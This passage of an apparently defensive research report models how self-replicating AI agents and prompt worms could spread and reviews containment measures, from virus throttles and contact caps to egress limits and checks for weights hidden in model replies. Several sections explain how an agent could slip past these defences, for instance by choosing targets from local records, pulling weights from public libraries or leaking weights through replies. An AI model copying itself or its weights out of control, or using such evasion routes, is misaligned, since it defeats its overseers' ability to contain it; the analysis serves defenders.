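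*AgentWorm* also concludes that more frequent cleaning can't prevent an ecosystem-wide outbreak by itself. At the highest cleaning rate shown, 50% per cycle, 37% to 58% of agents remain infected. But in the same model, cleaning more than 67% per cycle would end the outbreak for the most resistant language model, and more than 81% for the most compliant. Whether anyone could clean that fast depends on how long a cycle lasts, and the projection measures time in cycles, not hours. Finding two-thirds of all infections would be very hard in an hour, but might not be in a month.

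Two other choices in the projection bias it in opposite directions. Its success rate counts only infections in which the harmful payload also runs, which understates the spread because an agent can pass the prompt on without running the payload. Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, passed the prompt on in 55% of trials but also ran the payload in only 40%. The projection also keeps the success rate constant from one infection to the next, which overstates the spread if the prompt weakens as it is passed along. When agents passed the instruction on in their own words, its wording grew vaguer and less authoritative, and chains averaged three hops in a test that allowed five. Chains averaged more than four hops when the prompt travelled as a web link or a downloadable add-on.

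| Projection | What gets copied | Growth | Supply of targets | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's simulator | Model and harness, on data-centre GPUs | Doubles about every 53 minutes | Unlimited | None |
| Zhou and Freeman | Small model, on household devices | Doubles every few days | Plentiful and easy to enter | None in the setup-time calculation |
| *AgentWorm* | A prompt, using models that others run | Up to 5.2-fold per cycle | 40,000 agents | 5% per cycle, or 50% in a second scenario |

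The projections describe different programs, so they don't contradict each other. The first two programs differ mainly in how long a copy takes to set up the next one. The third is a prompt, which needs almost no setup but can spread only where someone already runs a suitable agent.

### How many hosts there are

The supply of suitable hosts limits how large an outbreak can get, but it has little effect on early speed. At a doubling time of 2.2 hours, one copy would need about 29 hours to fill 10,000 hosts, and filling ten times as many would take only about seven hours longer. The supply is very different for stolen GPUs, rented GPUs and household devices.

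How far an agent could spread on stolen GPUs depends heavily on the size of its model. Qwen3.5-122B needs two data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and the smaller models that copied themselves need one. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model would fill at least 63 of those GPUs, so a copy could run only in a large cluster, whose owner would probably notice the lost capacity.

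Smaller models could also run on gaming PCs. Air and colleagues point out that their 27- and 35-billion-parameter models fall under the 40-billion limit that the research group Epoch AI uses for high-end consumer graphics cards. At 54 gigabytes, the 27-billion-parameter model would not fit in such a card's 32 gigabytes of memory, but a version compressed to 13.5 gigabytes would. Compression may reduce accuracy somewhat, and Palisade did not measure how it affects replication.

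Air and colleagues give no count of suitable machines. If, for example, a million machines had a large enough GPU and an agent could reach and break into 1% of them, the ceiling would be 10,000 copies, which is below the 11,000 in the first worked example. The ceiling is proportional to that percentage, which nobody knows and which would change whenever someone published a new flaw in software that GPU servers commonly run.

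An agent that rents its hardware can spread without exploiting a weakness in anyone's machine, but it needs money. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give for an A100, a thousand copies using one A100 each would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. An agent that earned less than its rent would stop growing when its money ran out. Prices may rise. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports the writer Dwarkesh Patel's argument that a GPU running the equivalent of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year. That is about $29 an hour, roughly ten times the present price of an H100. At that price, an agent that earned little would find it harder to rent GPUs, and stealing them would be more profitable.

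Household devices are far more numerous, but each can hold only a small model. Saxton ran a model with one billion parameters on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and asked it to control three devices. It tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. A capable model has to be spread over several of these machines, since one with 9 billion parameters takes 4.5 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter.

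Zhou and Freeman estimated how many copies of an agent could run on a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which had more than two million devices at its peak. Assigning 15 devices to each copy, as in their experiment with TV boxes, gives about 133,000 copies. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that these copies would together produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 H100 GPUs.

At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second, that many groups would produce only 52,000 tokens a second. The higher figure requires 0.6 tokens a second per group. A group might reach that by working on several requests at once. The boxes work in series, as 差评 points out, so each one waits while the others do their share of the work on each token. A second request could use some of that idle time, raising total output without making any single reply faster. By either figure, two million devices match the output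 of a few dozen data-centre GPUs.

The estimate also assumes that the devices can form stable groups. In the experiment, all 15 boxes were on the same local network, but few homes have 15. Spreading a group over several homes would add a delay to each handover. If each delay were 50 milliseconds, 15 handovers would increase the time per token from 2.5 seconds to 3.25, which is tolerable if the agent doesn't need to work quickly.

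Losing devices is a bigger problem. If each device has a 1% chance per day of being switched off or cleaned, a group of 15 has a 14% chance of losing at least one on any given day. If the number of copies doubled every few days, losses at that rate would cancel much of the growth, unless the group could quickly find a replacement and send it the missing piece of the model.

Agents that use someone else's model are not limited by the supply of hardware that can run one. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents like OpenClaw that consist of a few text files and call outside models for their reasoning. Such an agent can copy itself to almost any computer. The number of copies depends on how many model accounts it can pay for or steal, and the companies that run the models can close those accounts.

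### More copies, but no more thinking

The two-million-device estimate shows why the number of copies is a poor measure of an outbreak. Its 133,000 copies share the output of 40 H100s, so each has about one three-thousandth of a GPU. Forty copies with an H100 each would have the same total output, but each could finish a break-in before a TV-box copy had read the host's first reply.

This difference also affects growth. In the design by Guan and colleagues, infected machines without a GPU send their requests to infected machines that have one. Suppose that G machines have GPUs and each can serve c copies at full speed. The first cG copies all work normally. Any further copies have to share, so the number of attempts per day stops rising with the number of copies:

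new copies per day = afp × (N or cG, whichever is smaller)

Growth is exponential while N is smaller. Once N is larger and the agent finds no more GPUs, the right-hand side is constant, so growth is linear.

For example, suppose that a single GPU host can serve ten copies at full speed, and that each copy makes half a new copy per day at that speed. One copy becomes ten in 4.6 days. After that, the whole group adds five copies a day, however large it gets. On day 20 there are 87 copies, compared with 22,000 if growth had stayed exponential. If defenders also remove a constant fraction of the copies each day, the total levels off when they are removing five a day.

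The linear growth in the Toronto experiment has the same form, though it may have had other causes.

If some of the newly infected machines have GPUs, growth can become exponential again. Let g be the share of new hosts with a GPU. When cg is at least 1, the agent gains computing power at least as fast as it gains copies, and the shortage disappears. When cg is less than 1, growth before removal is still exponential in the long run, but its rate is multiplied by cg.

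In the Toronto network, 5 of 33 machines represented GPU hosts, so g, the share of machines with GPUs, was about 15%. If each GPU host could serve ten copies, cg would be 1.5 and there would be no shortage of GPU capacity. If only one machine in a thousand had a GPU, cg would be 0.01 and the doubling time would be a hundred times as long as with no shortage. Hundreds of printers and cameras, infected over a week of harmless-looking growth, could then depend on a single GPU host.

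While the agent has only one GPU host, disconnecting that host stops every copy from working, even though all the infected machines still hold the agent's files. Import AI quotes the Toronto team's claim that taking down a single point cannot stop the worm, but this is true only once the agent has several GPU hosts.

### Which unknown matters most

The following table starts from a base case in which each attempt takes 54 minutes, 10% of attempted hosts are suitable, a third of attempts on suitable hosts succeed, and defenders remove half of all copies within 10 days. It then changes one input at a time. The 10% is illustrative, but the ranges for success rate and attempt time come from the Palisade experiments. The last column shows the expected number of copies after a week, starting from one copy and assuming all copies can work at full speed.

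| Input changed | Range | Doubling time | Copies after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | – | 21 hours | 290 |
| Share of attempted hosts that are suitable | 0.1% to 100% | Shrinks, to 2.2 hours | Fewer than 1, to every suitable host |
| Time spent on each unsuitable host | 54 minutes to 1 minute | 21 hours to 2.5 hours | 290 to every suitable host |
| Success on a suitable host | 6% to 81% | 7.6 days to 8 hours | 2 to 1.4 million, if that many hosts exist |
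| Time per attempt | 60 to 30 minutes | 23 to 11 hours | 150 to 37,000 |
| Time until half of the copies are removed | 1 day to never | 3.7 days to 19 hours | 4 to 470 |

The share of suitable hosts matters most, partly because it is the least certain. Varying it alone changes the result from an outbreak that dies out to one that runs out of new hosts within days. The 6% and 81% success rates also give very different outcomes, but better models and harnesses will probably push the success rate toward the upper end.

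The time an agent spends on each unsuitable host has received less attention, but keeping it short can make up for even a very low share of suitable hosts. If only 0.1% of the hosts an agent tries are suitable, the number of copies shrinks under the base-case assumptions. If the agent can reject each unsuitable host in a minute, the number instead doubles about every two days, despite removals.

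## Limiting the rate of new connections and outgoing data

An agent that can quickly rule out unsuitable hosts may spread even where few hosts suit it. Defenders can make spreading harder by limiting how many machines each host contacts and how much data it sends. The data limit helps because an agent that carries its own weights must send a very large file to copy itself.

### The virus throttle

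*Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) describes a way to slow worms without having to recognise them. A spreading worm connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. An ordinary computer makes new contacts more slowly and often returns to machines it has contacted recently.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built this into a program that checks every attempt to open a connection:

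1. If the destination is on a list of up to five recent contacts, the connection goes ahead at once.
2. If the list has a free place, the throttle adds the destination and lets the connection through.
3. Otherwise the request joins a queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue, along with any others for the same destination. That destination replaces the oldest one on the list. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the oldest entry drops off, which leaves room for one new contact.
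5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections from the host.

Because the throttle delays requests instead of dropping them, a mistake usually costs a legitimate user a second or two.

A program that tries v new machines a second adds about v − 1 requests a second to the queue, so it should fill the queue in 100/(v − 1) seconds. At 20 tries a second, that is 5.3 seconds. Twycross and Williamson measured 5.4 seconds, and five connections got out in that time. Faster programs filled the queue sooner than calculated, presumably because they sent requests in bursts. Nimda filled it in a quarter of a second and got one connection out. Slammer filled it in 0.02 seconds and got none out.

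They also released Nimda on a network of 16 Windows machines. Without throttles, it infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines barely changed that. With throttles on three quarters, Nimda infected about half the machines in the same time and had not infected all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it did not spread. These are averages of ten runs on a tiny network, so the intermediate results are rough.

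The throttle restricts only a machine's outgoing traffic, so the machine can still be infected. Because the benefit goes to other people's machines, each owner has little reason to install a throttle.

A worm that makes no more than one new contact a second never fills the queue, but a random scanner spreads slowly at that rate. Code Red infections would have doubled every 2.3 hours instead of every 23 to 26 minutes, and Slammer infections every 11 hours instead of every 8.5 seconds.

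### Where to put the limit

If a share q of hosts have throttles that completely stop a worm from spreading from them, the worm's early growth rate falls from K to K(1 − q). Throttles on half of all hosts would have lengthened Code Red's doubling time to only about 50 minutes, and throttles on 90% would have lengthened it to about four hours.

Limits on edge routers, which connect an organisation to the internet, have the same weakness because each covers only its own organisation. A backbone router carries traffic for many organisations, so a limit there slows a worm about as much as limiting every host whose traffic passes through the router. But a backbone limit doesn't affect traffic that stays inside an organisation, which is where NotPetya mostly spread.

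Jamil and Chen modelled hosts as members of closely connected groups and found that an outbreak slows exponentially as more hosts get protection. This may be the same effect measured differently, because if the growth rate falls in proportion to q, the number of infected hosts at a given moment, e^(K(1 − q)t) for each initial copy, falls exponentially with q. They also found that limiting both incoming and outgoing traffic works much better than limiting outgoing traffic alone. In the simple model, limiting incoming traffic as well reduces early growth only if throttles slow the worm without stopping it, since a host whose throttle stops the worm completely passes nothing on anyway. If three quarters of hosts have throttles and each limit blocks half of the worm's attempts, limiting outgoing traffic alone cuts the growth rate to 63% of K, and limiting both directions cuts it to 44%.

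A limit also needs a good measure of suspicious behaviour. *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) compared several schemes on real traffic and attack records from a large network. Schemes based on DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses, had substantially lower error rates than the others. Most ordinary programs look up a name before they connect, but a worm that generates random addresses connects without a lookup. Zeng, Hu and colleagues argue that a single threshold for a whole machine can't both contain worms and accommodate programs that legitimately use the network heavily, so they propose a separate limit for each running process.

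Twycross and Williamson ran their throttle inside the host's operating system, where an agent with administrator rights could switch it off. The throttle can also run on a gateway, with a separate list and queue for each machine behind it. Running it there is safer against an agent that takes full control of its hosts.

### A limit on the total number of contacts

Sellke and colleagues cap the number of different machines a host may contact over a period of weeks or months. A host that reaches the cap goes offline for a thorough check before its count restarts. Hosts that stay below the cap get the same check at the end of the period. If the checks find the worm, a slow worm takes longer to reach the cap than a fast one but can't contact more machines.

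Let M be the cap and p the chance that a contact produces a new copy. As in the earlier branching process, x is the chance that the line descending from one copy dies out. Each of the M contacts must either fail, with probability 1 − p, or produce a copy whose own line dies out, with probability px, so

x = (1 − p + px)^M

One solution is always x = 1. The right-hand side curves upward and has slope Mp at x = 1, so a second solution exists between 0 and 1 only if Mp is greater than 1. If Mp is 1 or less, the outbreak is certain to die out. Mp is R, and the largest safe cap is 1/p, rounded down.

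| Program | Chance that a contact produces a copy | Largest safe cap |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, with 120,000 vulnerable hosts | 1 in 35,791 | 35,791 |
| Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts | 1 in 11,930 | 11,930 |
| Agent that succeeds on a third of suitable hosts, 1 host in 1,000 suitable | 1 in 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Toronto agent, 1 host in 20 vulnerable | 1.95% | 51 |
| Toronto agent, every host vulnerable | 39% | 2 |

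The 39% combines the Toronto agent's success rates for breaking in and for installing a copy. It applies to a single attempt, but the cap counts only different machines, so the agent can try the same machine any number of times. In the Toronto runs, it eventually spread to about 62% of hosts. At 62%, the largest safe cap is one contact, or 32 if one host in 20 is vulnerable.

An outbreak that is certain to die out can still grow large first. The expected total, counting every generation, is 1/(1 − Mp) hosts for each initial copy. Ten initial copies of Code Red would infect about 17 hosts in all with a cap of 5,000, about 60 with a cap of 10,000 and about 4,000 with a cap of 11,900. A cap therefore needs to be well below 1/p to keep outbreaks small.

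A cap could have contained Code Red without disrupting normal use. Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of outside connections from 1,645 hosts at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Of these hosts, 97% contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so a cap of 5,000 would not have affected any of them. A cap of 51 might suit a printer or a camera, but it would disrupt web browsing, especially now that a single page may load material from dozens of servers. A cap of two would make office work impossible.

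The calculation also requires nearly every host to have the cap. An infected machine without one can keep making copies until someone removes it.

### Agents that choose their targets

The Palisade agent spent about 54 minutes on each hop. In that time, Williamson's throttle would have let it contact more than 3,000 new machines, though it needed only one. Most of its connections went to the machine it was attacking, which would already have been on the throttle's list of recent contacts, so the throttle would have delayed the agent by seconds at most.

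An agent that has to search for suitable hosts makes more contacts, but it can still spread without exceeding the throttle's limit. Suppose that one host in 1,000 is suitable, an attempt on a suitable host takes 54 minutes and succeeds a third of the time, and the agent checks one new host every three seconds. That rate is well under the limit, yet the number of copies would double every 4.2 hours if none were removed.

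A cap on total contacts would hinder this agent more. It needs about 3,000 contacts per new copy, so a cap of 1,000 would lower its R to about 1/3. Such caps work less well against agents that know more about their targets. Local network records, stolen login details or a prepared list might raise the share of this agent's contacts that are suitable targets from one in 1,000 to one in 20. It would then need only 60 contacts per copy and could avoid most of the cap's effect.

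A later version of the scheme by Sellke and colleagues counts only attempts to reach unused addresses. This disrupts legitimate users less and also contains worms that favour nearby addresses. But an agent that takes its targets from records of real machines rarely tries an unused address, so it would use little of its allowance.

Limits on requests to commercial AI services don't help either if the agent runs an open-weight model on stolen hardware. Guan and colleagues call such central controls "structurally irrelevant" to their design. Infected machines without a GPU constantly send requests to a GPU host, but a throttle on new connections lets these through because they keep going to the same machine.

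### What an upload cap does to a model file

Even an agent that chooses its contacts carefully can't easily make its weights small. The following table gives the time to send one copy at different upload caps, assuming the sender uses its whole allowance. The two middle columns show the same 27-billion-parameter model at half a byte and two bytes per parameter.

| Upload cap per host | Slammer (404 bytes) | Compressed model (13.5 GB) | Uncompressed model (54 GB) | Large closed model (1 TB) |
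|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 0.03 milliseconds | 18 minutes | 72 minutes | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 0.3 milliseconds | 3 hours | 12 hours | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 milliseconds | 30 hours | 5 days | 93 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 32 milliseconds | 12.5 days | 50 days | 2.5 years |

At the lowest cap, Slammer could still send about 30 copies of itself every second.

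If each copy sends the model to one host at a time, the number of copies can't double faster than one transfer takes. An outbreak shrinks if defenders remove half of the copies in less time than that. If defenders detect intrusions in a median of 10 days, the figure used earlier, and remove each copy when they detect it, capping each host's outgoing data at 0.5 megabits per second would stop the 54-gigabyte model even if every attack succeeded. The compressed version would require a cap of about 0.12 megabits per second. If several copies each sent part of the file, the cap would have to be only about 30% lower, because it applies to every sender.

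Half a megabit per second is too slow for many ordinary uses, such as a good video call. A daily allowance of 5.4 gigabytes would slow the agent just as much on average but still permit short bursts. Faster detection also allows a looser cap. If defenders removed half of the copies within a day, a cap of 5 megabits per second would be low enough for the uncompressed model.

### Upload caps at AI developers

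For a closed model, the first transfer matters most, and it has to cross a network the developer controls. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the appeal of capping outgoing data there. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, whatever their method.

Anthropic's policy groups safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) based on what its models can do. The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025 included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights. These controls were among more than 100 security measures, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In the accompanying report, Anthropic says it expects the first implementation to need correcting.

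A developer can't set the cap near zero, because customers need their answers. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies and collect them through customer accounts. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long this would take:

days = (model size × fraction left after compression) / (data per account per day × number of accounts × share of data that can hide weights)

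In their example, the model has 1.8 trillion parameters and takes up 3.6 terabytes. The attacker uses 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and hides weights in a tenth of the data. That yields 0.6 gigabytes a day, so the theft would take 6,000 days, or 188 if the attacker first compressed the weights to 1/32 of their size. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, compression raises the attacker's chance of finishing from about 0.2% to 83%.

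The type of output matters even more than compression. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and under four days with it. Half an hour of audio and half an hour of video a day would cut that to under four hours, even without compression. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the servers that hold the weights separate from those that send finished images, audio and video to users, so that only the language model's output has to leave the protected servers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text generally compresses better than weights do, so developers can set a tighter cap if they compress text before sending it. It also suggests having a weaker model write the full reply, with the most capable models communicating only by answering the weaker model's questions under a strict limit on bits.

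The assumed compression to 1/32, or half a bit per parameter, is optimistic for the attacker. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, about a fourteenth of its size, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gives about 25, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. At 0.58 bits, the score fell to 48.4. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits, but it was retrained much less after compression. Their evidence that larger models compress further is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on how well the compressed models perform.

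This method is also much more useful to a thief than to a replicating agent, because a thief has to retrain the model only once, while an agent that sent its weights in this form would have to retrain it on every new host. The smaller model needed a billion tokens of further training to recover. For a 27-billion-parameter model, that much training would take roughly two weeks on one A100, even if it fitted in memory.

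### Checking replies for hidden weights

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the share of outgoing data that can hide a model's weights. A language model usually picks each token at random from several likely candidates. An attacker who controls the server can encode information in that choice, for example by choosing one word for a 0 and another for a 1, and the text still reads normally.

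Computers generate this randomness from a starting number called the seed. A trusted second server can run the same prompt with the same seed and work out which token the first server should have chosen. Small numerical differences between machines sometimes change the result, so a mismatch doesn't prove an attack. But those differences mostly matter when two candidate tokens are almost tied, so other mismatches are more suspicious. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues report that this check reduces the information an attacker can hide to less than 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

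Turning such a check into an alarm is harder. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 method classes as dangerous. Across 250 replies, the rule raised a false alarm on nearly every harmless stream. It also missed every attack by an attacker who did not know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so the fault lies more with the simple rule than with their check.

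The new test first measures how often harmless replies contain mismatches of different sizes. It then accumulates evidence over many replies, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, as long as traffic remains similar to the calibration traffic. It caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only in near-ties. On one of the four models, the test detected none of these attacks within 250 replies, and they leaked up to 0.03 bits per token.

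At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000. The remaining leak is therefore much more useful for stealing passwords and keys than for stealing a large model.

Rinberg and colleagues say the method does not protect against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, which leaves a gap for self-exfiltration. If an agent can read its own weight files and writes their contents into its replies, the second server, given the same input, would produce the same text, so the comparison would not flag it. Developers would have to deny the model access to those files, or use a cap or a separate filter to catch the output.

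### Ways around an upload cap

An agent that runs an open-weight model can avoid the cap on outgoing data by having the new host download the weights from a public library, as happened in some of the Palisade runs. Limiting large downloads on machines with GPUs would slow the agent, but the owners of those machines have the most reason to download models. A library could refuse to supply a particular model, though anyone who already has the file can offer it elsewhere.

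A cap at the edge of a company's network also doesn't limit transfers between machines inside it, so a copy that gets in can send its weights to other machines at the internal network's full speed. Caps on each machine would limit these transfers, but they would also slow backups, software distribution and shared storage.

These limits disrupt normal work least on machines with a narrow job. A payroll database has little reason to send 54 gigabytes to a machine it has never contacted, so its owner can set a low cap and exempt the backup server. The same cap would disrupt work on a shared research cluster, which moves files of that size every day and also has the GPUs that an agent needs.

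## Automatic detection and quarantine

A traffic limit applies to every machine all the time, so it can't be very strict. Quarantine can be much stricter because it cuts off only the machines that look infected. But it works only if a detector picks out the right machines before they infect many others.

### How much time defenders have

Moore and colleagues include three delays in a defence's reaction time: noticing the infection, telling everyone who takes part in the defence, and switching the defence on. The tolerable delay depends on how long the number of copies takes to double, since ten doublings turn one copy into about 1,000.

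| Program | Doubling time | Time to about 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Code Red | 23–26 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Agent whose 54-minute hops all succeed | 54 minutes | 9 hours |
| Agent in the earlier base case, with 1 host in 10 suitable | 21 hours | 9 days |
| Agent on household devices | 3 days | 30 days |

Nobody could have organised a response to Slammer in 85 seconds. Against an agent, people have hours or weeks, provided that someone notices it.

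Each new copy of an agent gives defenders another chance to detect it, so they may find one sooner than the median of 10 days that companies take to detect a single intrusion. If each copy runs the same daily risk of discovery, there is a 50% chance that someone has found at least one once the copies have run for a combined total of 10 days. With a growth rate of r per day, this happens when there are about 1 + 10r copies. The agent that doubles every 54 minutes would have about 190 copies by then, after seven hours. The one that doubles every 21 hours would have nine, after just under three days, compared with the roughly 2,800 it would make in 10 days. The one on household devices would have three, after five days.

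People rarely monitor household devices, so the last estimate is probably too optimistic. The first discovery also protects other people only if the finder realises that the program copies itself and warns them. Someone who mistakes it for an ordinary break-in may clean one machine and tell nobody.

### Blocking addresses and filtering content

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated two ways to contain a worm. Address blocking drops all traffic from machines known to be infected, so the blocklist must be updated for each newly infected machine. Content filtering drops any traffic that contains the worm's bytes, so one update covers every copy.

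The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and each copy making 10 infection attempts a second. In the ideal case, every uninfected machine on the internet took part in the defence and received each notice at the same moment. Moore and colleagues judged each defence by its result after 24 hours in the worst 5% of runs, because a worm that by chance spreads quickly early on gets well ahead of the average. Without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of hosts on average after four hours, and about 80% or more in the worst 5% of runs.

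To keep infections below 1% of hosts, address blocking had to react within 20 minutes and content filtering within two hours. The 20 minutes follow from the worm's speed. At 10 tries a second, a copy finds a vulnerable host every 2³²/(10 × 360,000) seconds, which is 19.9 minutes. If defenders block each copy τ minutes after it starts, then early in the outbreak

R = τ / 19.9

and the outbreak dies out if τ is below 19.9. The real Code Red seems to have been about half as fast as the simulated one, so it would have allowed 33 to 37 minutes. Slammer would have allowed 14 seconds.

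Some vulnerable hosts would escape the simulated worm even with a reaction time over 20 minutes, although Moore and colleagues say it would eventually infect them all. A blocked copy can no longer infect other hosts, so the outbreak follows the SIR model, in which some hosts always escape. With a reaction time of 30 minutes, the reproduction number (R) is 1.5 and the worm reaches 58% of hosts. At two hours, R is 6 and it reaches nearly all of them.

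Content filtering allows more time because the worm spreads unchecked only until the filter starts, then stops spreading everywhere. In two hours, the simulated worm grows about 420-fold on average, which leaves it well short of 1% of hosts. For a worm making 100 tries a second, address blocking had to start within three minutes to hold infections to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 tries a second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes.

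Content filtering's advantage over address blocking depends on every copy sending the same bytes. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed completely at each host, defenders would need a separate filter for every infected machine, and the advantage would disappear. A replicating agent that devises a new attack for each host comes close to this case. To contain it, defenders would have to cut off copies before they make an average of one new copy each.

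The agent's slowness more than makes up for this. If an attempt takes 54 minutes and a third of attempts succeed, a copy needs 2.7 hours to make another even if every host it tries is suitable, and 27 hours if one host in 10 is. Both are longer than the two hours that content filtering allowed against the simulated Code Red. The difficulty is recognising the infected machines at all.

### Which networks have to take part

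Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They used a map of the 11,582 separately run networks that made up the internet in July 2001, placed Code Red's real victims on it, and set the content filters' reaction time to two hours.

The worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable hosts in a day when three-quarters of customer networks had filters at their borders, but it reached less than 5% when the 40 best-connected internet providers had filters. Filters at the large providers work better because so much traffic crosses their networks. The 10 largest alone were on 88% of the paths between vulnerable hosts.

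Even small gaps in filtering matter when a worm is fast. Filters at the 100 largest providers missed about 1% of the paths between vulnerable hosts. A worm making 100 attempts a second still reached at least 18% of hosts within a day, even if the filters started in under a second. Without filters, the worm would have grown exponentially at a rate of about 28 per hour. The unfiltered paths left it with 1.1% of that rate, which is enough to double every 2.2 hours.

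A slow agent would gain much less from such gaps. If filters blocked 99% of its attempts, the agent that doubles every 54 minutes would double about every 2.6 days. But providers' filters, like backbone traffic limits, miss anything that stays inside a company.

Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, therefore put the defence inside the company's network, which they divide into many small cells, ideally with only a few machines each. A device at the edge of each cell blocks machines that appear to be searching for others to infect. The device is part of the network equipment, so a worm that controls a machine can't switch it off. Every cell needs one, because a single unwatched machine that tries 10 addresses a second can work through a network of 65,536 addresses in under two hours.

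### Counting failed connections

Those devices look for failed connections. A worm that guesses addresses fails to connect more often than ordinary users do, because most of the addresses it tries have no machine that answers. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used this difference to build a test that needs very few observations.

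The test considers only a machine's first contact with each address. It assumes that 80% of an ordinary machine's first contacts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. After each contact, it updates the ratio

Λ = P(outcomes so far if the machine is a scanner) / P(outcomes so far if it is ordinary)

which starts at 1. A failure multiplies Λ by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a success divides it by 4. To catch 99% of scanners and flag at most 1% of ordinary machines, the test flags a machine when Λ reaches 0.99/0.01, or 99, and clears it when Λ falls to about 1/99. Since 4³ is 64 and 4⁴ is 256, a machine is in trouble once it has four more failures than successes. A scanner that succeeds a fifth of the time gets there after an average of 5.4 contacts.

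Jung and colleagues ran the test on recorded traffic entering two research sites. It caught every scanner that the sites' existing detector had found, after each had contacted about four addresses. It also caught 72 of 83 machines with known worms, and the other 11 had contacted too few addresses for a decision. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory it wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless machines, or 1.2%, and 29 of those were web crawlers and proxies, which contact many addresses. At the smaller site it flagged none of the 96 harmless machines. A simpler rule in the widely used detector Snort flagged any machine that contacted five addresses within a minute, and 38.5% of its alarms at Berkeley were wrong.

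The test depends heavily on how often ordinary connections fail. If a share q of a machine's first contacts fail, the chance that the test flags it before clearing it is

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)⁴)

The chance of wrongly flagging a harmless machine is 0.4% when 20% of its contacts fail, but 16% when 40% do. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) point out in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that machines and services in many networks now come and go. That would make ordinary failures more common.

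By the same formula, the test would probably miss an agent that finds its targets in local records. If only 5% of the agent's first contacts fail, the test flags it about once in 130,000 cases and otherwise classifies it as ordinary.

Weaver and colleagues simplified the test so that cheap network hardware could run it. Their version keeps a count for each machine, adding one for each failed connection and subtracting one for each successful one, and blocks the machine when the count reaches about 10. It can catch a scanning machine in under 10 tries if the machine was previously idle, and in under 30 if it was busy. The count also drops by one each minute, so a worm can keep scanning indefinitely at about one failure a minute.

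That limit is much stricter than Williamson's throttle, which allows one new contact per second. Weaver and colleagues compare the two in a network of 65,536 addresses with 256 vulnerable machines. A worm that aims half its tries at this network needs 512 tries per victim. Each copy would therefore infect a new machine every 8.5 minutes under the throttle and every 8.5 hours under the stricter limit, which would give people time to step in.

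How far a fast worm spreads depends on how many victims each copy finds before a device blocks it. If a copy gets 10 tries and aims half of them inside the company, R is five times the share of internal addresses that are vulnerable, so the outbreak dies out if that share is below 20%. Above 20%, the devices can help each other by lowering their limits slightly each time another device blocks a machine. In one simulated setting, each block lowered the limit by only 0.03%, which means about 2,300 blocks to halve it, yet this greatly reduced the share of vulnerable machines that the worm infected. But a burst of false alarms also lowers the limits, which causes more false alarms, and Weaver and colleagues warn that an attacker could trigger this deliberately.

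Methods that detect scanning don't cover worms that already know their targets. Jung's dissertation, *Real-time detection of malicious network activity using stochastic models*, adds a test for these worms, based on how quickly a machine contacts new machines. The test would catch a worm working rapidly through a list, but not an agent that spends most of an hour on each target, because that agent contacts new machines no faster than an ordinary user does.

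### Recognising an attack by its content

A signature is a pattern of bytes that identifies an attack. In the early 2000s, several systems produced signatures automatically by finding strings of bytes that recurred in suspicious traffic. They failed against worms that re-encode their code before each attack, because no long string stayed the same.

Newsome, Karp and Song observed in *Polygraph* (2005) that parts of a worm's attack message have to stay the same even when the worm's code changes. To reach the flaw, the message must follow the format that the vulnerable program expects, and often include a particular memory address. Nearly all of the more than 15 flaws they examined required some fixed bytes. Each fixed fragment is too short to identify a worm by itself, so Polygraph combines several.

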